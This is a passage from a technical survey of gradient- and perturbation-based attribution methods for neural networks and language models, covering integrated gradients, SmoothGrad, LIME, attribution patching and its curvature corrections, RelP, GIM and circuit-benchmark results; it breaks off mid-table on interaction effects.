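Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x_1, x_2) at the input (1, 3), again with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients gives the first input the full change of 1, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline. Shapley values give each input 0.5, because the output rises only once both inputs have changed from their baseline values. The researchers say that preferring one result is somewhat subjective. They also note that Shapley values require combinations of input and baseline, such as (1, 0), that may be very different from anything in the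 training data. This is a fair objection, but integrated gradients may also use unusual inputs, such as a photograph at half its normal brightness, which lies on the straight line from a black image.

Sundararajan and colleagues also argue for the straight line mathematically, stating that among methods that integrate gradients along a single path, only this one always gives the same score to interchangeable features with equal values. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) note that other researchers have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and present four sets of axioms that do single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. These results still leave the choice open, because a researcher who prefers the Shapley value's axioms will get a different score.

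### Eight methods as linear fits

*Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) shows that eight common methods fit a linear model g to the network f around the input x. Each method chooses the g with the lowest average loss over a set of perturbed inputs. The methods differ only in the perturbation distribution and the loss. The loss is either squared error, which compares the outputs of f and g, or gradient matching, which compares their gradients.

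| Method | Perturbation distribution | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous LIME | Gaussian noise added to x | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added to x | Gradient matching |
| Plain gradient | Gaussian noise added to x, with σ shrinking to 0 | Gradient matching |
| Integrated gradients | x multiplied by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | x multiplied by a random factor that approaches 1 | Gradient matching |
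| LIME | Random features set to zero, with more weight on copies close to x | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Random features set to zero, with the weights that produce Shapley values | Squared error |
| Occlusion | One random feature set to zero | Squared error on the drop in output |

In the SmoothGrad row, the linear model has the same slopes w everywhere, so the gradient-matching loss for each noisy copy of x is the squared distance between w and the gradient of f at that copy. The point with the smallest average squared distance to a set of points is their mean, so the best w is the mean gradient, which is SmoothGrad's definition.

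In the occlusion row, each perturbation removes a single feature, and g predicts the resulting drop in output. Because g has one weight per feature and no perturbation removes two features, setting each weight to the measured drop gives zero error. This perfect fit provides no evidence about how the output changes when two features are removed together.

Han and colleagues checked the correspondence on small networks trained on tabular data. They computed explanations for 100 inputs with seven of the methods, once with a standard software library and once by fitting the linear model. The two versions of each explanation were very similar.

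Some scores don't fit this framework, such as DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed. DeepLIFT replaces the slope of each nonlinear unit with its average slope between a reference input and the actual one. Sundararajan and colleagues show that it can give different scores to two networks that produce the same output for every input. A linear fit to the function f could not do that, because it depends only on f and not on how the network computes it.

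### Why SmoothGrad and continuous LIME agree

The methods in the first two rows of the table use the same perturbation distribution but different losses. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, prove that the two methods still give the same scores on average. Continuous LIME computes its scores without gradients, by running the model on inputs drawn from a Gaussian distribution centred on x and fitting a linear model to the outputs by ordinary least squares.

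The proof is short for a single feature. Let a be a random input with mean x and standard deviation σ, and let p(a) be its probability density. The slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of a and f(a) divided by the variance of a, so continuous LIME's score is

cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

SmoothGrad's score is the average of f′(a). The slope of a Gaussian density is

p′(a) = −(a − x) · p(a) / σ²

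Integrating by parts moves the derivative from f to p, and substituting this formula for p′ then gives

average of f′(a) = ∫ f′(a) p(a) da

= −∫ f(a) p′(a) da

= (1/σ²) ∫ (a − x) f(a) p(a) da

= cov(a, f(a)) / σ²

The last step holds because a has mean x. This equality is Stein's lemma. With several features, the inverse of the noise's covariance matrix replaces 1/σ².

For example, take f(a) = a³ at x = 1 with σ = 0.5. The slope is 3a², and its average over the noise is 3x² + 3σ² = 3.75. With enough noisy points, the least-squares line through them also has a slope of 3.75. Both values approach the plain gradient, 3, as σ shrinks.

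The result holds only if both methods use the same Gaussian distribution, with an invertible covariance matrix, meaning the noise varies in every direction. The derivative of f must exist almost everywhere, and its average size must be finite. The linear fit must weight all samples equally, not penalize large coefficients, and use the features as they are instead of sorting them into bins. LIME's software sorts features into bins by default, and LIME for images and text switches features on or off, so the result doesn't cover LIME as most people run it.

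The integration by parts also requires that f has no jumps, but the paper's statement of the lemma omits this condition. Suppose a model outputs 0 below a threshold and 1 above it, and x is at the threshold. The derivative is zero everywhere except at the threshold, so SmoothGrad gives 0, but the least-squares line has a slope of about 0.8 when σ is 0.5. Networks built from ReLU units don't have jumps, but decision trees do.

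SmoothGrad and continuous LIME scores agree on average, but they will differ when computed from a limited number of samples. Agarwal and colleagues derive bounds in which the number of samples needed grows with log d for SmoothGrad and d · log d for continuous LIME, where d is the number of features. In the experiments, both methods needed far fewer samples than the bounds suggest, and SmoothGrad converged faster. Continuous LIME has the advantage of needing only the model's outputs, so a researcher can use it to estimate smoothed gradients for a model whose weights are unavailable.

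### The no-free-lunch theorem

A linear explanation gives each feature a weight, and the predicted effect of removing several features is the sum of their weights. In the example of min(x_1 + x_2, 1), the output drops by 0 when either input is removed alone and by 1 when both are removed. Occlusion gives weights of 0 and 0, which correctly predict both single removals but are off by 1 for the joint removal. Integrated gradients gives 0.5 and 0.5, which correctly predict the joint removal but are off by 0.5 for each single removal. Weights of 1/3 and 1/3 are off by 1/3 in all three cases, and any other pair is off by more than 1/3 in at least one case.

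Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Every linear explanation has a largest loss over all possible inputs, and D is the smallest value this largest loss can take. They show that however accurate an explanation is on one perturbation distribution, there is another on which its largest loss is at least D. The proof constructs this second distribution along the line from x to the input where the explanation's loss is largest. The loss at that input is at least D by the definition of D. If the network is itself linear, D is zero and the theorem imposes no limit.

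The theorem guarantees only that one bad input exists. The distribution that contains it might be one that nobody would use, and the average loss over that distribution could still be small. An experiment by the same researchers is better evidence that the problem matters in practice. They ranked features with each method, perturbed the lowest-ranked ones and measured how much the prediction changed, which should be little if the ranking is good. When they replaced features with zero, the best methods were LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input. When they added Gaussian noise, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient were best. The pattern was the same on life expectancy and home loan data. A test of this kind therefore favours methods that share its perturbation distribution. The random deletions used to test ContextCite also favoured such methods.

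#### When two scores disagree

Two scores that describe different changes can both be correct, so the choice between them depends on the question, as it did for leave-one-out and Shapley values. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad suit questions about small changes to the input. Integrated gradients, like the Shapley value, divides the total change in the output among the input features.

A gradient of zero alongside a large integrated-gradients score suggests that the output has levelled off, as it does in the example with two inputs. When the output oscillates, the gradient can be large while the perturbation score is zero. If f(x) = sin(πx) and x = 1, the slope is −π, but replacing x with zero does not change the output, which is 0 at both points.

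In theory, some pairs of scores should match, such as SmoothGrad and continuous LIME under the same noise. If they disagree, the most likely causes are too few samples, a jump in the function or an error in the code.

More generally, Han and colleagues recommend methods that recover a linear model's weights exactly. For continuous data, these are the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and continuous LIME. The other methods in their table return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Their recommendation suits a researcher who wants the weights, but in the investment example, following it would mean rejecting the score that correctly identifies where most of the predicted capital comes from.

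### An early comparison of occlusion and gradients

Ancona and colleagues compared these methods in 2017, before the linear-fit framework existed. They set random groups of n features to zero and calculated the correlation between the drop in output and the sum of the features' scores. They tried 100 groups for each n, on 1,000 inputs per dataset. The networks classified handwritten digits, photographs and film reviews.

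Occlusion did best when the groups of features were very small, and its correlation fell steadily as they grew. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were better at capturing the joint effect of many features. The researchers removed pixels from one image of a digit one at a time, starting with the highest ranked. The output fell faster with occlusion's ranking for about the first 20 pixels, but after that integrated gradients had found the more influential set. They suggest that no single pixel mattered much in an area with many similar ones.

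On a shallow film-review network, all the methods gave equivalent results because each word contributed almost independently of the others. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the methods they compared can match the measured drop in output for feature groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly, in which case all the methods coincide. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, the gradient methods were poor at predicting even whether a feature raised or lowered the output. The test always replaced features with zero, so it suited methods with a zero baseline, and it didn't include SmoothGrad or the plain gradient.

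### Attribution patching

Gradients can also estimate the effect of replacing an internal activation. Let a be a component's activation in the run that the researcher would alter, a′ its activation on the other prompt, and M the output score. Instead of replacing a at once, imagine moving it gradually:

h(t) = M(a + t(a′ − a))

At t = 0 the activation is unchanged, and at t = 1 the patch is complete. The effect of activation patching is h(1) − h(0), which equals the average slope of h between the two points. Attribution patching uses the slope at the start instead:

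estimated effect = (a′ − a) · (gradient of M at a)

The dot means that the researcher multiplies the change in each number by its gradient and adds the products. For example, if a = (1, 2), a′ = (3, 1) and the gradient is (0.5, −1), the change is (2, −1) and the estimated effect is 2 · 0.5 + (−1) · (−1) = 2.

The estimate is exact if h is a straight line, because the slope at the start then equals the average slope. M can be curved in every other direction without causing an error. If h rises but flattens out, the starting slope is steeper than the average and the estimate is too large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) reports such a curve for one connection in a model that completes Python documentation.

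The formula is gradient times input, with the other prompt's activation replacing zero as the baseline. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to papers from 2016 and 2017. Nanda named the method in *Attribution Patching* and used it to approximate activation patching in language models. For denoising, the gradient from the contrast run is multiplied by the clean activation minus the contrast activation. For noising, the two runs are swapped.

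The derivation also suggests how to make h closer to linear. Replacing a neuron's value before or after its nonlinear function has the same effect on the rest of the network, but Kramár and colleagues note that the estimate is better with the value after the function, because it then doesn't rely on a linear approximation of that function. They add that the logit difference may favour attribution patching because this metric, unlike log-probability, is linear in the final logits.

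#### Cost

Attribution patching estimates the effect of patching every component and position using two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. One backward pass is enough because it computes the gradients layer by layer, reusing the results for later layers when it reaches earlier ones. The gradient for an early head therefore includes its influence through all the later layers, as does the effect of a real patch.

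A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the total is equivalent to about four forward passes. The table compares this total with the computation needed to patch every component separately, for one pair of prompts.

| Model and components | Forward passes for activation patching | Equivalent for attribution patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, 144 heads at 15 positions | 2,160 | About 4 |
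| GPT-2 XL, 1,200 heads at 100 positions | 120,000 | About 4 |
| Chinchilla, all neurons at 1,024 positions | 2.7 billion | About 4 |

For GPT-2 XL, this is a 30,000-fold reduction in computation. Nanda concedes that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch each head at all positions together and then test only the important heads position by position. Confirming the highest estimates by patching also adds one forward pass per estimate. The reduction is largest for small units such as neurons. A study of whole layers on short prompts needs so few patches that there is little reason to estimate their effects.

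Edge attribution patching extends the method to connections between components. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, describes it and a later version that uses integrated gradients. The later version averages the gradient over several points, which accounts for some of the curvature in h, but each point requires another gradient computation. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* uses this version for all its circuits.

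#### Adding up the estimates

The estimates are linear, so they can be added. The estimate for an attention layer's output is the sum of the estimates for its heads, and the estimate for a head across all positions is the sum of its estimates at each position. Nanda warns that adding estimates works only within a layer. A head in layer 7 can act through a head in layer 8, so adding their estimates may count the same influence twice.

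Even within a layer, the sum of the estimates can be far from the effect of patching the components together. Suppose two heads in the same layer have outputs x_1 and x_2, the score is min(x_1 + x_2, 1), and both heads output 1 in the clean run and 0 in the contrast run. In noising, the gradient at (1, 1) is zero, so both estimates are 0. In denoising, the gradient at (0, 0) is 1 for each head, so both estimates are 1. All four estimates are exactly right for patching one head alone, which leaves the score unchanged in the clean run and raises it by 1 in the contrast run. But patching both heads together changes the score by 1 in either direction, while the estimates add up to 0 for noising and 2 for denoising.

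## Finding and correcting errors in gradient estimates

Suppose a component's activation is a single number a, the output score is the logistic function M(a) = 1/(1 + e^(−a)), and a patch moves a from 4 to 0. The score falls from 0.98 to 0.50, so the true effect is −0.48. Attribution patching multiplies the change in activation by the gradient at 4, where the function is nearly flat, and estimates −0.07. Using the gradient at 0, where the function is steepest, would give −1.00. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the slope changes near 4, moves the first estimate to −0.21, still less than half the true effect.

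In a search for important components, underestimates do more harm than overestimates. A researcher who patches the components with the largest estimates will soon discover any overestimates, but may never patch a component whose effect was underestimated.

### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common causes of underestimates in Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. One is saturated attention. When a patch changes a single key, the attention weight on that position is a logistic function of the match between key and query. If a head gives 98% of its attention to one token, a small change to that token's key barely changes the weight, but replacing the key may remove most of the attention. The same thing happens at a = 4 above.

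Their remedy is to recompute the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key, and to use the gradient only for the rest of the network. The estimate becomes the sum, over all the affected attention weights, of

(patched weight − original weight) · (gradient of M with respect to that weight)

If the score in the opening example were an attention weight, this formula would include the full change of −0.48. Correcting all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

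The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, for a total of 0.10. If the gradient overstates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true total.

To prevent this, Kramár and colleagues' GradDrop method computes the estimate once for each layer, each time setting the gradient through that layer's output to zero. It then adds up the absolute values of these estimates and divides by the number of layers minus one. In a 12-layer model where one layer carries the whole indirect effect, dropping that layer gives an estimate of 1.00, dropping the component's own layer gives 0, and dropping any of the other ten gives 0.01. The result is 1.10/11 = 0.10. The exact match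 with the true effect is a coincidence, but the component no longer looks negligible. GradDrop needs an extra backward pass for each layer.

The two changes together make up AtP*. Kramár and colleagues counted the forward passes that each method needed to find the components with the largest effects, including the passes for checking candidates by patching. Attribution patching needed far fewer than alternatives such as patching random groups of components, and AtP* needed fewer still. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to be specific to one prompt, so for such averages they recommend only the query and key correction for attention, and plain attribution patching for neurons. They compared only rankings, so their results don't show how accurate the estimated effect sizes are.

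### Curvature in the rest of the network

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, examined the sizes. With d for the change in activation and g for the gradient of M at a, the true effect is

M(a + d) − M(a) = g · d + ½ d · Hd + remainder

The first term is the attribution patching estimate. H, the matrix of second derivatives of M, describes how the gradient changes as the activation changes. M covers everything between the component and the output, so H does too. The remainder shrinks with the cube of the size of d, so when d is small, the error is mostly the middle term.

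Zhang and Wang argue that this error comes mainly from the network downstream of the patched component and hardly at all from the component's own nonlinearity. For neurons in three model families, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of the neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Correcting the estimates using only the activation function's curvature gave errors above 750%.

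The argument that later layers cause the error must be right for attention heads, because a head's output enters the residual stream through a linear step. It is less convincing for neurons. The paper's formula for the local correction leaves out how strongly the score depends on the neuron's output, so the correction was bound to do badly. In the paper's own measurements on Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% for neuron values before the activation function and 4.3% for values after it. Replacing either value has the same true effect, so most of the 35.2% seems to come from the activation function rather than later layers. This supports the advice of Kramár and colleagues to use the value after the activation function.

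#### The reliability score

Dividing the missing term by the estimate gives a reliability score:

R = |½ d · Hd| / |g · d|

A value near zero suggests that the estimate is accurate, and a value near 1 suggests that the error may be as large as the estimate. In the opening example, R is 0.14/0.07, or about 1.9, which is a clear warning. However, R can be small despite a large error if the curvature is small at the starting point and larger further on. If the patch moves a from 0 to 4 instead, the gradient predicts an effect of 1.00 and the true effect is 0.48, but R is zero because the second derivative of the logistic function is zero at 0.

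Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, counting an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. A threshold of R = 0.3 had a recall of 89% and a precision of 36%. Out of 1,000 estimates, it would flag 400, of which about 144 would be bad, and miss another 18 or so bad ones. Many of the false alarms and misses probably involve components with little effect. When Zhang and Wang divided components into quarters by the size of their true effect, the score separated good estimates from bad ones almost perfectly in the upper three.

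#### Adding the missing term

The obvious correction is to add ½ d · Hd to the estimate. A second backward pass gives Hd without computing the whole matrix H.

The correction can overshoot when the change is large. If a moves from 2 to −6 in the logistic example, the true effect is −0.88 and the gradient predicts −0.84, but the second-order estimate is −3.40, impossible for a score between 0 and 1. Zhang and Wang therefore also divide the change into K equal steps and compute a new gradient g(k) and matrix H(k) at the start of each one. The estimate is the sum over the steps of

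g(k) · d/K + d · H(k)d/(2K²)

The bound on the remaining error is proportional to 1/K². For the move from 4 to 0, two steps give −0.44 and four steps give −0.48, which is correct to two decimal places.

The table shows the average error for the five attention heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The estimates in the last column come from integrating the gradient along each head's own patch, using ten points.

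| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, Mary and John | 14.80 | 5.69 | 2.94 | 3.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 | not run |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 | 17.26 |
| GPT-2 small, Greater-Than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 | 32.98 |
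| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 | 40.57 |

In Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, which the researchers attribute to overshooting. Five steps brought the error below its original level. In most of the other cases, five steps removed far more of the error than one step did.

Correcting an estimate can also change which heads a study identifies. One head in layer 4 of GPT-2 small had the seventh-largest true effect on the Mary and John task, at 0.77. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.17 and ranked the head 27th, so a list of the top 20 would have left it out. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, well above the threshold.

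The remaining errors in the last two rows of the Mary-and-John and factual tests are puzzling. With enough integration points, integrating the gradient along a single head's patch should give the patch's exact effect. In Pythia-410M, however, the error was 17.26% with 10 points and 18.47% with 35. On facts in Gemma-2-2B, two approximations of the same integral agree to within 0.1 percentage points, but both are about 40% from the measured effects. Curvature may therefore not be the main source of these errors, which could instead come from a mismatch between the calculation being corrected and the patch being measured.

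#### When patching is cheaper

To compute R, a researcher needs d · Hd, which is also the quantity that the one-step correction adds, and can then make that correction with no extra work. Flagging helps researchers decide where to take several steps or run a real patch.

Actually patching a component is often the better choice. Isolating the component's curvature requires separate backward passes, whereas patching it requires a single forward pass and gives the exact effect. Integrating the gradient separately for each head also takes more computation than patching. With ten points for each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B, integration takes 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt, while exact patching takes 1,024 forward passes. Zhang and Wang estimate that the integration would occupy a processor for about 25 days per task, and call it infeasible.

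They also describe a version of their correction that needs less computation. It calculates the correction for all components together in two backward passes, then assigns each component its share. But this share includes the effect of changing the other components at the same time. Suppose the score is x_1 · x_2, with both values 1 in the clean run and 0 in the contrast run. Patching either one alone changes the score by −1, as the gradient predicts, but the joint calculation changes each estimate to −0.5. Liaw and colleagues faced the same problem when they estimated the effects of deleting passages, and they averaged over random vectors to cancel the unwanted terms. This requires repeated passes, though far fewer than one per component when there are many thousands of neurons.

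### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, October 2026) uses a small number of real patches to correct the other estimates. Two of its three authors wrote the curvature study, so the two papers are not independent evidence about how large the errors are.

The method relies on the observation that many errors on the same prompt have the same sign. It works as follows:

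1. Compute the gradient estimate for every component.
2. Sort the components into groups by the size of their estimates, and patch a few from each group.
3. Find the median error in this sample, and add it to the estimates of all the components that remain unpatched.
4. Spend the rest of the budget on patching the components with the largest estimates, and use the measured effects for these.

If the sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.40, the median, 0.03, is a sensible shift for most components, while the mean, 0.104, would be too large for all but one. The sample also has to include components with small estimates. In eight of nine tests, shifting the remaining estimates by the median error of the components with the largest estimates gave worse results than leaving them unchanged.

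Zhang and colleagues tested the method on neurons with a budget of 256 patches per layer. The baseline used the same computing time to patch the neurons with the largest estimates and left the other estimates uncorrected. The table shows how much lower the average error was with the new method.

| Model | Mary and John | Facts | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 17.4% | 26.2% | 19.9% |
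| Qwen3-14B | 24.0% | 12.3% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 17.3% | 17.5% | 13.7% |

These gains are consistent but may not matter for finding important neurons. In Gemma, both approaches identified the ten largest effects almost perfectly, so the correction mainly improves the estimates for less important neurons. This helps when researchers need an accurate total over thousands of small effects.

How much time the correction saves, if any, depends on the task and the accuracy required. With a target average error of 1% of the total effect in Gemma, the correction was 7.9 times as fast as patching alone on the Mary and John task. On subject–verb agreement, the correction was slower, taking 1.25 seconds per layer to reach the target, compared with 0.43 for patching alone. On the facts task, the correction missed the target, with an error of 1.20%.

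#### Reusing errors across prompts

The error in a head's gradient estimate may also recur from prompt to prompt. Zhang and colleagues used patching to measure the exact effects of some heads on a set of calibration prompts, then added each head's average error to its average estimate on new prompts. On prompts about facts, this lowered the error of the average effects by 75–79% in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, without any patching on the new prompts. Using the effects measured on the calibration prompts directly as the average effects on the new prompts gave an error 6 to 15 times as large, because a few prompts are enough to estimate the error of the gradient estimate but not the effect itself.

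The initial measurements save more computation than they use only in long studies. Where correcting the averages helped, the researchers project that the savings would match the computation used for these measurements after 500 to 2,700 prompts. They also used the calibration results to choose which heads to patch on each new prompt. At the smallest budget, this would take 1,900 to 24,000 prompts to save as much computation as the measurements used. In shorter studies, the computation is better used for more patches.

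The correction can also make estimates less accurate. On the Mary and John task in Qwen2.5-7B, it raised the error of the average effects by 52%. This probably happened because the calibration step measured heads mainly on prompts where their estimates were large, so the average error in the sample didn't match the average over all prompts. A researcher can catch this problem by patching some heads on a few new, randomly chosen prompts.

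### RelP

Another approach is to replace the gradient with a more stable multiplier. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes its multipliers from layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a network's output among its inputs by working backwards through the layers. The estimate is still the change in activation times a multiplier, and it requires the same amount of computation as attribution patching.

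RelP holds constant some quantities that ordinary differentiation would vary. One is the factor by which the model rescales the residual stream before each layer. Another is Φ(x) in the activation function GELU, which multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. RelP's multiplier for GELU is therefore the ratio of output to input instead of the slope.

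The difference can change the sign of an estimate. When x is −2, the output of GELU is −0.046, so raising x to 0 changes the output by +0.046. Multiplying the slope at −2 by the change in x gives an estimate of −0.17, while using RelP's multiplier instead of the slope gives the correct +0.046. The multiplier is exact here because the replacement value is zero, but like the gradient, it is an approximation when the replacement comes from another prompt.

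Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared both estimates with real patches on 100 pairs of prompts for the Mary and John task. The table shows the correlations for four of their eight models, listing attribution patching first and RelP second.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
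| Gemma2-2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

RelP was better in every comparison except attention outputs in GPT-2 small. It helped most with large components, where Kramár and colleagues had suspected attribution patching would be least reliable. The lower correlations in Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested, leave some doubt about how well RelP works in larger models. The test doesn't show whether the estimated effects are the right size, since estimates that were all half the true effect would still have a correlation of 1. RelP also requires researchers to choose suitable rules for each type of layer.

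### Edge attribution patching and GIM

Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of patching the connection from component i to a later component j as

(a′(i) − a(i)) · (gradient of M with respect to the input of j)

where a(i) and a′(i) are the outputs of i on the two prompts. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all the connections.

The version with integrated gradients, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over points along a path that moves all the activations together from one prompt's values to the other's. Ten points take ten forward and backward passes, regardless of the number of connections. This takes much less computation than integrating along each component's own patch, but each score describes a connection's contribution while everything else is changing too. Even a perfect integral therefore wouldn't equal the effect of patching that connection alone.

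GIM, which Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, is designed to estimate joint effects. Suppose an attention head divides its attention equally between two tokens whose values are both 1, and gives almost none to a third token with a value of 0. Its output is 1. If one of the first two tokens is removed from the attention calculation, its weight shifts to the other and the output stays at 1. Removing both lowers the output to 0. Edin and colleagues call this compensating shift attention self-repair, and prove that it makes the gradient nearly vanish even when the tokens jointly affect the output. By their criteria, it occurred in every input they examined, on average between 65 and 1,200 times per input.

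GIM makes three changes to the backward pass:

- It recomputes the attention weights at a higher temperature, which spreads attention more evenly and so brings in tokens with different values. The gradient then no longer cancels out.
- It treats the rescaling of the residual stream as constant, as RelP does.
- It halves the gradient where the network multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. If a query is 4x and a key is 5x, their product is 180 at x = 3. Setting x to zero lowers it by 180, but the gradient predicts 360.

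Halving the gradient is exact only when both quantities depend fully on the patched component. If the component affects the query but not the key, the ordinary gradient of the product is already correct, so GIM's estimate is half the true value.

#### Two different targets

In tests by Zhang and Wang, GIM was less accurate than attribution patching for single heads. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small, its error for the five most important heads was 54.71%, compared with 18.07% for attribution patching. It was significantly worse in 12 of 13 comparisons. This is largely expected from GIM's design, because it estimates the joint effect of patching several tokens. When other tokens make up for a patched one, the true effect of the single patch is smaller than that estimate.

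The result also depends on the test. When the same researchers took the median error over all heads in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered it from 4.4% to 2.6%. GIM assumes that a perturbation always changes several attention scores together, and Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the joint effect is the right target only when it does.

### Results on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

The benchmark tests circuits, which changes the target from single patches to many changes at once. Each method ranks a model's connections. The benchmark keeps the highest-ranked ones and replaces the activations on the rest with those from a contrast prompt. Faithfulness is

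(circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

where each term is a logit difference. The benchmark calculates this for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The circuit performance ratio is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit–model distance, the main score in *MIB*, is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

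The table gives performance ratios on the public test set. The GIM column comes from Edin and colleagues, and the other columns come from Zhang and Wang. The version of Zhang and Wang's curvature correction shown here uses five steps and treats each connection separately.

| Model and task | Edge attribution patching | EAP-IG | Curvature correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, Mary and John | 1.19 | 1.83 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
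| Qwen2.5-0.5B, Mary and John | 0.27 | 1.64 | 1.76 | 2.02 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, multiple choice | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 2.47 |
| Gemma-2-2B, Mary and John | 1.28 | 3.29 | 2.15 | 3.54 |
| Gemma-2-2B, multiple choice | 1.47 | 1.58 | 1.97 | 2.52 |
| Gemma-2-2B, easy science questions | 1.43 | 1.60 | 1.94 | 2.36 |

GIM has the highest or joint highest ratio in every row. Its average over all the benchmark's tasks, including several with Llama-3.1-8B, is 2.13, compared with 1.56 for EAP-IG and 0.93 for edge attribution patching.

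Measuring the effect of each connection more accurately doesn't necessarily lead to a better circuit. Edin and colleagues report that when every connection is actually patched separately, the ratio is 2.30 in GPT-2 small but only 1.21 and 0.85 for the two Qwen tasks, where GIM reaches 2.02 and 2.47. Patching one connection at a time misses connections that can substitute for each other, and a circuit that leaves out all of them will fail.

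However, a method can get a high ratio even if its circuits behave quite differently from the model. A ratio of 2 means that, averaged over sizes, the circuits have twice the full model's preference for the right answer. This happens because they leave out connections that favour the wrong answer, so a method scores well by telling helpful connections from harmful ones.

The distance penalises such exaggeration, and on this measure GIM is only about as good as EAP-IG. The five-step curvature correction had a smaller distance than EAP-IG in five of the six settings in the table. The largest improvement was on multiple choice in Qwen, where the distance fell from 0.070 to 0.027. Edin and colleagues object that the distance ignores the sign of a connection's effect when choosing the circuit, so a method that correctly gives a harmful connection a large negative score will include it and may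 do worse. The distance still deserves more weight when the goal is a circuit that reproduces the model, including its errors.

### Screening, flagging and verifying

Gradient estimates are most useful for deciding which components to patch. For a study of single components, the results above suggest this procedure:

1. **Screen by gradient.** Estimate every component's effect on each pair of prompts. For neurons, use the value after the activation function. For queries and keys, recompute the attention weights. For the residual stream and whole layers, use RelP, or skip the estimates if there are few enough components to patch them all.
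2. **Flag doubtful estimates.** Look for components with a large change in activation but a gradient near zero, components on which attribution patching and RelP disagree strongly, and, if computing the curvature is affordable, components with a reliability score above 0.3.
3. **Verify by intervention.** Patch the flagged components and those with the largest estimates, continuing down the list until the measured effects are too small to matter. Most of the flags may be false alarms, but each costs only one forward pass per pair of prompts.
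4. **Sample the rest.** Patch some of the remaining components at random. If none of 300 has an effect above the chosen threshold, the researcher can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the remainder do.

One per cent of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Gemma-2-9B is about 140, so that many important neurons could remain undetected. For a stricter check, Kramár and colleagues patch random groups of components. For each component, they compare the average effect of the groups that include it with that of the groups that don't. This gives an upper limit on the effect of any component the search missed, if the effects within a group roughly add up.

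## Perturbing components that depend on each other

The effects of perturbing components one at a time often don't sum to the effect of perturbing them together, because one component's effect can depend on the state of another. Suppose two components both have activation 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrast prompt, and the output is the larger of the two activations. Noising one component (giving it its contrast value in the clean run) leaves the output at 1, but denoising it (giving it its clean value in the contrast run) raises the output from 0 to 1. If the output is instead the smaller of the two activations, noising one component lowers the output from 1 to 0, and denoising it changes nothing.

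### The interaction term

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derive an exact formula for this disagreement. Let Y(m, r) be the output score when the component under test has its activation from prompt m, and everything that bypasses it in the residual stream comes from prompt r. Later layers run normally. With 1 for the clean prompt and 0 for the contrast prompt, the two effects are

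denoising effect = Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)

noising effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1)

Subtracting the first from the second gives the interaction:

interaction = Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) − Y(1, 0) + Y(0, 0)

So the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus the interaction. Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure indirect effect, a term from causal mediation analysis.

| Output | Clean | Contrast | Noised | Denoised | Pure effect | Interaction | Noising effect |
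|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
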